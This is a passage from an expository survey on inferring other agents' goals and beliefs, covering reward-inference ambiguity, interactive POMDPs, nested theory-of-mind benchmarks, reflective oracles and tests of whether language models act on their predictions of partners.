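Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy produce it when the program applies one to the other, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest such pair. Conversely, a short piece of code can turn the policy into "she wants to do exactly what she does" or "she wants nothing", so these odd descriptions are about as simple as any that fit the policy. The reversed description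 is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

They also argue that the sensible description is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might itself work by planning towards her goals, and then the sensible description could be about as simple as the odd ones. Even then, simplicity would not favour the sensible description over the others, including the reversed one.

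The problem need not affect prediction, because all these descriptions imply the same behaviour, but it does affect a robot that is supposed to help. Suppose Ann searches the empty drawer. If the robot assumes she wants to do exactly what she is doing, it has no reason to mention the shelf. To recognise her mistake, the robot needs an assumption about her goal that it cannot get from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever a robot does without knowing someone's reward function, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

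### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People constantly infer each other's goals, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a machine needs them too. One example is the softmax rule with a positive β, which rules out the reversed description.

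It may be too strong, however, because the softmax rule treats mistakes as random, whereas people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who has resolved to stop buying pastries but gives in every morning will look like someone who simply wants pastries. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore wrote particular biases, such as putting too much weight on immediate rewards, into the planner and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This works only for biases the designer has included. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible approach, which starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

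The robot can also use its record of what Ann has seen to infer her beliefs. If it assumes that people learn where things are by seeing them, it can infer her false belief about the key's location before she moves. Her walk to the drawer is then good evidence that she wants the key.

The robot could also ask her what she wants. Her answers are also behaviour it has to interpret, so it must assume that she usually tells the truth and knows what she wants. Both assumptions are reasonable when the question is about a key, but they are less safe for larger questions, because people's accounts of their own values can depend on details as small as the order of the questions.

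Looking inside the agent might not reveal what it wants and believes either. Commenting on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a way to translate the brain's state into beliefs, preferences and biases. This is less of a problem for a robot trying to understand another robot with explicitly stored goals, since the two could share them.

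A self-monitoring robot can also use its own history as evidence. Its log can record what it wanted, what it believed and what it then did, which gives it labels that nobody has for Ann. Rabinowitz and colleagues make a similar suggestion about people, whose metacognition gives them access to some of their own mental states. They think this information might be rich enough to learn from, though it may also be biased and noisy. The robot could use its log to learn how goals and beliefs lead to actions, then apply the result to Ann. This would again risk egocentric projection, for instance if Ann often forgets things and the robot never does.

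## Beliefs about beliefs, and agents that model each other

So far, the robot has modelled only Ann's beliefs about the key, but she may be modelling the robot too. Suppose she knows that the robot usually tells people when it has moved their things. She comes back, the robot says nothing, and she concludes that it thinks the key is still in the drawer. The silence has strengthened her false belief. To foresee this, the robot has to represent Ann's beliefs about its own beliefs.

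Researchers count this kind of nesting in orders. "Ann believes the key is in the drawer" is first order, and "Ann believes that the robot believes the key is in the drawer" is second order. Agents have orders too. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an order-0 agent as one that treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, an order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, and so on, so no agent expects its partner to be of the same order as itself.

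### A state space with other minds in it

The interactive POMDP lets an agent plan around someone who may also be planning around it. It extends the POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), which describes a single agent that acts without knowing exactly what state the world is in. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state, updates these after each action and observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time. A POMDP can include other people only as noise. Ann's habit of moving things would appear as a small chance that objects move by themselves, and this chance would stay the same however long the robot watched her.

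Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, make the other agent part of the state. For agent i dealing with agent j:

IS(i) = S × M(j)

S is the set of physical states and M(j) is the set of possible models of j. Each "interactive state" combines one physical state with one model. A model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action, or it can include j's beliefs, goals and senses. Since j may be modelling i, j's beliefs can be about i's beliefs, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a version that stops at a chosen level l:

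- IS(i, 0) = S
- IS(i, l) = S × Θ(j, l − 1)

Θ(j, l − 1) contains every combination of goals, abilities and beliefs that j could have if j's beliefs were nested to level l − 1.

After each step, the robot has to use each of its models of Ann to predict her action, then work out what she would have observed and how her beliefs would have changed. The framework assumes that neither agent can directly read or rewrite the other's model, so the robot can change Ann's beliefs only through something she observes, such as a spoken sentence.

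In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, two agents play a game with two doors. Opening one door gains 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. An agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's growl, which reveals its side with 85 per cent accuracy. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so the growls the other agent has already heard no longer help locate it. An agent that treats the other as noise has to trust every growl a little less, whereas one that models the other can estimate when it is about to open a door, and can also listen for the creak of the door opening.

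This precision takes a lot of computation. Suppose the key can only be in the drawer or on the shelf, and the robot knows everything about Ann except her beliefs. Rounding every probability to the nearest tenth keeps the number of interactive states finite, and the table shows how many the robot has to consider.

| Level | What each state specifies | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the key is | 2 |
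| 1 | Where the key is, and how likely Ann thinks each place is | 22 |
| 2 | Where the key is, and what Ann believes about the key and about the robot's belief | About 89 million |
| 3 | The same, one level deeper | About 10⁷³ |

Without the rounding, a level-2 belief generally has no finite description, as Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) explain in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*. They track a limited sample of states, but they draw the same number of samples at each level, so the total still grows exponentially with depth. A designer could instead consider at most M models of the other agent at each level. With l levels, the planner then has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

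*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation needed to predict the other agent so that it grows linearly with the depth of reasoning. It assumes that the other agent can observe the whole state, which works well when that agent's senses are good. A robot that made this assumption about Ann would predict that she would go straight to the shelf, because an agent that sees everything has no false beliefs.

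### Two walkers in a corridor

Deeper modelling would not always help, even if it required no extra resources. Suppose Ann and the robot are walking towards each other along a corridor with room for two, and both habitually keep to the window side. An order-0 walker follows the habit. An order-1 walker expects the other to follow the habit, so it moves to the wall side. An order-2 walker expects the other to move to the wall side, so it stays by the window.

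| | Ann is order 0 (window) | Ann is order 1 (wall) | Ann is order 2 (window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is order 0 (window) | Collide | Pass | Collide |
| Robot is order 1 (wall) | Pass | Collide | Pass |
| Robot is order 2 (window) | Collide | Pass | Collide |

Two order-1 walkers collide because each expects the other to follow habit, but both adjust their paths instead. If Ann is order 1, the robot can avoid a collision by following its own habit without thinking about her. Moving up to order 2 would also avoid a collision with Ann, but it would make the robot collide with anyone who simply follows habit. The robot therefore needs to know how deeply the other person is reasoning.

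### Estimating the partner's order

Mu and colleagues built language-model agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 and paired them in cooperative games. In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds without communicating. They get 5 points whenever their choices differ and nothing when they match, so the maximum is 75. The game starts from a round in which the choices matched. If both agents chose A, an order-0 agent switches to B, while an order-1 agent expects its partner to switch and so stays with A. Two order-0 agents therefore never score, because they switch together every round, and neither do two order-1 agents, because each keeps waiting for the other to switch.

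The other tasks were two small grids, which the agents had to cross without blocking each other, and a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and make onion soup.

| Task | Orders one apart | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, seeing the partner's last choice (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, seeing counts of past choices (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
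| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Second grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

Two agents that chose between A and B by tossing coins would average 37.5 points, so badly matched reasoning was much worse than no reasoning.

The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues propose runs three models of its partner, one for each order, rather than keeping to a fixed order. After every step, it checks which models predicted the partner's move. In the Follow-the-Leader version, the agent uses the model with the fewest errors so far. In the Hedge version, each error multiplies a model's weight by about 0.37, and the agent picks a model at random in proportion to the weights. Both versions give the agent an estimate of how well its model fits its partner. The robot needs the same kind of estimate for its model of Ann.

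With partners of a fixed order, both versions did nearly as well as a correctly matched agent. In the A-or-B game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 points with partners of order 0 and order 2, and 70 with partners of order 1, losing only one round. Orders 0 and 2 behave identically in this game, as they do in the corridor, so the agent does not need to tell them apart.

When two Follow-the-Leader agents played each other, however, they scored 0, presumably because both saw the same failures, applied the same rule and switched choices at the same moment. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points when they saw only the last choice and 64 when they saw the counts, because their random choices eventually broke the symmetry.

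The benefit also depends on the task. Mu and colleagues tested a version with three options, where a partner's choice leaves two good replies, and made the language model's output more random. Mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. Because both things changed at once, we can't tell which mattered more. In Overcooked with a mix of partners, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, but so did an agent trained by reinforcement learning with no explicit model of its partner. All the language-model agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which is now an old model.

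### Questions that only look nested

Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2, but tests of language models go further. A test question might be, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where it went, so the question doesn't require fourth-order reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests of higher-order theory of mind contain questions like this.

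They propose to measure a question's "effective order" instead. Take "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is?" and split it into a short question (where does Ann think the key is?) and the full one. For each, find the latest event that settles the answer. The effective order is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

Here k is the number of people named and s_j is the event that settles the question about the first j of them. If Ann and Ben put the key in the drawer together and nothing else happens, one event settles both questions, so r = 1. If Ben then leaves and Ann watches the robot move the key to the shelf, the move settles what Ann thinks, but what she thinks Ben thinks still depends on the earlier event, so r = 2.

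A model could still get this second question right by reporting what Ben himself believes. We can rule that out by having Ben secretly see the key on the shelf through the window. Ann and Ben then both know the key is on the shelf, but Ann thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer, so only a model that tracks what Ann thinks Ben believes will answer "in the drawer".

You et al. checked the hardest questions in three existing benchmarks. The effective order matched the advertised order in 36.2 per cent of ToMi's second-order questions, 6.6 per cent of ExploreToM's second-order location questions, and 2.5 per cent of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions. In 85 per cent of the fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. DEL-ToM's large gain on Hi-ToM, described earlier, is therefore weaker evidence about deeply nested beliefs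 than the benchmark's labels suggest.

The researchers built their own benchmark, HOPTOM, in the reverse of the usual order. They first decided who would see what and who would know about it, then confirmed that each part of a question depended on a different event, and only then wrote the story. HOPTOM has 200 stories and dialogues with 1,000 certified questions, 200 at each order from one to five. Another 800 control questions allow some kind of shortcut.

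### Recording who knew what others knew

Their method for answering such questions, HOPTRACE, is a more elaborate version of keeping a separate store for each agent. A language model reads the story once and records, for each event, the location it revealed, who learned that location, and who knew that the others had learned it. An ordinary program then uses these records to answer the question. For a question about what Ann thinks Ben thinks, the program searches backwards for the latest event that Ann knew Ben had witnessed and reports the location recorded for it.

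The table shows the percentage of correct answers without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it replies. The two columns for direct answers cover certified questions, and the last three columns cover all 1,800 questions.

| Model | Direct, 1st order | Direct, 4th order | Step-by-step prompt | SimToM | HOPTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 32.5 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.2 |
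| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 16.0 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 17.0 | 57.7 | 40.8 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 14.5 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 72.3 |

SimToM was no better than a step-by-step prompt for two of the models and clearly worse for the other two. This is not surprising, because SimToM filters the story for one character, while these questions are about what one character thinks another has seen.

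Extended thinking raised the average score for direct answers from about 20 to 60.5 per cent at fourth order, and from about 22 to 57.9 per cent at fifth. HOPTRACE with extended thinking reached 83.2 and 85.8 per cent. The low scores in the table therefore reflect quick answers and understate what the models can work out.

The answer format also affected accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the stories rose from 34.0 per cent with open questions to 92.4 per cent with seven options to choose from, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4 to 58.3 per cent. Options can give clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but such a large rise suggests that Opus 5.5's score on open questions is a poor guide to its ability.

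People also find the questions hard. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, correctly answered 58.3 per cent of the certified first-order questions and 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order ones.

When two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered fourth-order questions directly, 75 per cent of Gemma's errors and 50 per cent of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question. In these cases, the models had followed the chain of beliefs only part of the way. When the researchers hid one paragraph at a time, hiding the one that settled the shorter question usually affected these answers most, and hiding the one that settled the full question hardly affected them.

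HOPTRACE's average accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points when its records listed who knew about an event but not who knew that others knew. Having the language model apply the search rules instead of the program lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on average, though GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost little. The program answered all 90 questions in a test set correctly when it used hand-corrected records, and 73.1 per cent when it used records the models had written. The perfect score is largely expected, because the same rules define the correct answers, but it shows that the remaining errors arise when the model reads the story and has to work out who noticed what.

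### A grain of truth

All these methods stop at some fixed depth. Two equally capable agents that are learning about each other cannot each reason one level deeper than the other. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, for example, considers only the hypotheses that its partner is order 0, order 1 or order 2. It does not consider a partner that also adapts, so all three hypotheses are false when it meets a copy of itself.

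An agent has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that a grain of truth is enough for agents to learn to predict each other in an endlessly repeated game whose rules they know. If each agent also acts as well as it can given its beliefs, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone.

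The difficulty is finding a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who hold them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

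Adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Adding player 1's new strategy to the list changes player 2's beliefs and best reply. That reply may now be missing from player 1's list, and adding it changes player 1's best reply again.

Including every strategy that a computer program could carry out does not help either. An agent that considers all of them and replies optimally is not itself a computable program, so its own strategy is not among those it considers. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two agents that model each other cannot both be the more powerful one.

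### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about each other and themselves. A query asks whether a program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It has similar freedom when a program might never produce an output.

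Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

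Two robots in the corridor could each ask the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to take the window side, then take the wall side if the answer is "yes" and the window side if it is "no". The oracle can answer "yes" to robot A and "no" to robot B. A then takes the wall side and B takes the window side, so both answers are true and the robots pass. Neither robot has to work through "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks", because the oracle's answers are already consistent with each other.

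The set of strategies that a program can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They prove that Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

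If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. A player might start out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will lead to disaster, and so never find out that this is false. In Leike and colleagues' example, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. The first player can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads, although either could do better by changing. Both papers avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, which makes the agent explore enough to learn. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and acts for a while as if it were true.

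### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents of Leike and colleagues have beliefs about their surroundings, which may contain other agents, but they treat their own actions as free choices from outside. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in the world it has beliefs about. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", which describes how the agent itself will behave as well as how everything else will. The agent therefore predicts its own next action, and learns from that action once it has taken it:

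w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here w(λ | h) is the probability of universe λ after the history h, λ(a | h) is the probability that λ gives to the agent's action a, and ρ(a | h) is the average of those probabilities over all universes, weighted by w.

This matters when an agent predicts the behavior of others that resemble it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. If a robot suspects that its opponent runs the same software, its own action is evidence about what the opponent will do.

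| Universe | Before acting | If the robot cooperates | If the robot defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the robot cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the robot cooperates, it expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. If it defects, it expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. It should therefore cooperate. An agent that ignores the evidence in its own action estimates a 50 per cent chance that the opponent will cooperate, whichever action it takes itself. It expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the robot's estimate of the probability that the opponent will match its action is above 5/7, or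 about 71 per cent.

Many decision theorists would reject the first calculation. They would argue that the robot's choice does not cause the opponent to do anything, and that defecting gives the robot a better result whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. They chose it partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, so the cooperation results from their choice of theory as much as from self-prediction.

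The benefit for prediction does not depend on that dispute. A robot that has learned how it behaves at a blocked doorway can expect a robot of the same type to behave similarly. This resembles simulating others with a self-model, except that the agent here learns from evidence how similar the other is. It also starts with a bias towards similarity, because Meulemans and colleagues give simpler universes a higher initial probability, and a universe where two agents share a program has a shorter description than one where they run unrelated programs. This is a reasonable starting point for a fleet of robots, but with Ann it would encourage egocentric projection until her behaviour corrected it.

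Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the researchers call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. They also prove that a suitable predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as "infinite-order theory of mind", but the agents don't need to work through infinitely many levels because their predictions about each other are already consistent.

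### Why nobody can build this robot

Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical. A reflective oracle is only limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. A robot that has two seconds before it meets Ann in the corridor cannot use an answer of unknown quality. The guarantees about learning also concern the long run, and the agents have to weigh every possible program as an explanation of what they see.

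Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful idealisation of current systems built on large predictive models, because those systems also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. Despite this similarity, their agents' guarantees do not extend to a trained network, whose predictions draw only on what its training has equipped it to represent.

Convergence also does not ensure a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the two players may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.

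Finally, the proofs about reflective oracles assume that all the agents consult the same one. In the corridor, one oracle might send robot A to the wall and robot B to the window, and another, equally consistent oracle might do the reverse. If A consults the first and B the second, both take the wall side and collide. Engineers could give two robots the same approximate oracle, but this would not work with Ann, who does not have one.

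## From predicting another agent to acting on the prediction

The robot may correctly predict that Ann will go to the drawer but not use that prediction when deciding what to do. Theory of mind includes both making and using such predictions, but for years most tests of language models covered only making them. These tests gave a model a story about someone like Ann and asked what she believed or where she would look.

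### What the story tests showed

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's newer language models did well on false-belief stories, and he suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests, and GPT-4 matched or beat the human participants on several.

Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 how fragile such results could be. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who reads the label and can't see inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it was full of chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn.

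*ToMBench* (2024) describes the suspicion as a "Clever Hans" problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. *FANToM* (2023) adds that language models scored below human level on broader tests at the time. Many questions in the nested-belief benchmarks that You and colleagues examined could also be answered using a shortcut.

A correct answer can also hide mistakes about the rest of the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a test should cover the whole set of beliefs behind an answer.

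The study uses 895 stories from ToMBench for two tasks. In the first, a model lists the facts of a story and what each character believes. In the second, it receives a reference version of this list and labels each entry in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it, and who has access to the information.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at labelling them, with 86 per cent accuracy. Models extracted plain facts more reliably than characters' beliefs. Access to information, such as whether Ann knows about the move, was one of the hardest labels, and the ten models got it right only 56 to 75 per cent of the time.

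How well a model listed beliefs did not reliably predict how well it answered ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but said that a character knew about an event that happened in their absence.

The absolute scores should be treated with caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 decided which entries matched them. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking stayed much the same. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

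### Games against an opponent that adapts

A game tests whether a player can use what it infers about another player. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play two games against computer opponents.

In the inspection game, the player acts as an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work only when the employer inspects. Over 150 rounds, the simulated employer tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. Some of the models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

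| Player | Average payoff per round, standard prompt | Average payoff per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as the 67 human players, and the other groups did significantly worse.

Predicting first helped every model tested with it, but accurate prediction cannot be the whole reason. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better, and Gemini worse, yet all three earned much more than with the standard prompt. Under that prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked in more than 95 per cent of rounds, which made them easy to exploit. Part of the gain probably came from varying their choices.

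The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names. The three opponents reasoned at different depths, and each match lasted 40 rounds. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and it was the only player whose score rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. People's scores fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell steeply.

However, the comparison with people wasn't entirely fair. The models received a list of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. People also faced all three opponents in turn, while each run of GPT-5 met only one, so GPT-5 never had to detect a change of opponent. Still, GPT-5 clearly used information about the opponent to choose its moves. These runs took place between August and October 2025, so by then the claim that language models can predict but cannot act on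 their predictions was too general.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the two abilities separate names and measures. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. Over T rounds, they measure failures of each as:

- Literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))
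- Functional regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

The partner's actions are a₁ to a_T, and the predictions of them are â₁ to â_T. φ can replace actions with more abstract things, such as goals or beliefs, and D measures how far the predictions are from the truth. In the second line, rₜ is the reward the agent gets in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have got by playing the best possible response to this partner.

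Suppose an opponent plays rock in every one of ten rounds. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that predicts rock every time but still picks its own moves at random expects this score in each round:

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

| Agent | Correct predictions | Expected points in ten rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts rock, plays at random | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicts rock, plays paper | 10 | 10 | 0 |
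| Predicts nothing, always plays paper | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first agent has a perfect literal theory of mind but earns no points from it. It plays randomly, which is the game-theoretic equilibrium and protects it against even the cleverest opponent, but it doesn't need that protection against this simple one.

The last agent has zero regret by luck. It would draw every round against an opponent who always plays paper and lose every round against one who always plays scissors. Testing an agent against a single opponent therefore cannot show whether it adapts. Riemer and colleagues suggest judging a task by how much an agent loses by using the best response to one partner against another. With opponents who always repeat a randomly chosen move, the loss averages 1 point per round, so the task requires adaptation.

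Riemer and colleagues ran this experiment for 100 rounds with opponents that always played the same move. They asked each model for its predictions separately from its moves, and calculated how much it would have lost if it had acted on those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
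| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move but played little better than random. The simple program, which counts what has happened before and tries out each move, did far better than either of the older language models.

Better information did not fully solve the problem, because the models often failed to choose the right move even when the prediction was certain. Mixtral received a prediction that was right 92 per cent of the time before choosing, and still lost 0.643 points per round. Llama 3 70B received the opponent's actual next move and lost 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. It still did worse than a program that had to work out the opponent's next move itself.

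DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the four, shows the opposite gap. It played well but often answered the separate prediction questions incorrectly. This may be because it worked out the opponent's habit while choosing a move and did not repeat that reasoning when asked for a prediction. It also adapted less reliably to partners that responded to its moves. In rock-paper-scissors against such a partner, its regret rose to 0.906 per round.

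An agent can predict another agent well but respond to it badly, or the reverse, so a test of one ability can't replace a test of the other. Riemer and colleagues also point out that functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of anyone's mind, since an agent can learn which response works without representing why.

### Knowing what someone knows and using it

A similar gap appears outside games. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, contains very short stories about people who lack a piece of information. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to the supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

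Most of the models in the original experiments answered the first question reliably. They were worse at predicting what Mary would do, and worse still at judging her behaviour, although both answers follow easily from the fact that she cannot see the mould. Reminding a model of its own answer about her knowledge helped considerably, so the models could often draw the inference but did not do so unprompted.

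*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a simulated house, where two or more agents with private information have to complete a task together. An agent may be barred from some rooms, and each can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knows which cabinet an object should go on. That agent has to realise that its partner doesn't know this and send the information in time.

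Task completion measures functional theory of mind. At the end, the agents answer questions about what the others know, which measures literal theory of mind. Juneja and colleagues first checked that agents could complete each task when they knew everyone's secrets, to rule out failures unrelated to theory of mind. The table shows average success rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions correct | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions correct |
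|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

The standard tasks don't support such a general conclusion. Both Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering questions, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and only o3 showed the expected gap. The generator for the hard tasks was given mostly examples that current models had failed, so selection partly explains the low completion rates there. The questions on the hard tasks also seem easier, since all four models answered more of them correctly.

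Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In the cabinet task, the agent told its partners which cabinet was correct only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Other agents opened a fridge without telling the teammate who needed to know, or repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter.

### From a prediction to a change of plan

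Suppose the robot is carrying laundry upstairs when Ann comes back for her key. To help her, it has to do four things:

1. It predicts what she will do. She will probably go to the drawer, because she did not see the move.
2. It estimates how uncertain this is. She may have been at the window, so the robot gives the drawer a probability p.
3. It works out how the prediction affects the value of each action it could take.
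4. It decides whether to interrupt the laundry.

For the third step, the robot can calculate the expected value of each action:

V(action) = Σ P(what Ann does | action) × U(action, what Ann does)

The probability depends on the robot's action, because telling Ann about the shelf changes where she will go. U is the value of the result. Suppose Ann would lose five minutes searching the drawer in vain, or one minute listening to the robot. If the robot stays silent, she loses 5p minutes on average, so it should speak if p is above 0.2.

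The second step matters because a robot that considers only the most likely outcome can choose the wrong action. If p is 0.3, Ann will probably go to the shelf, so such a robot will stay silent. But silence wastes 1.5 minutes on average, so speaking is still better.

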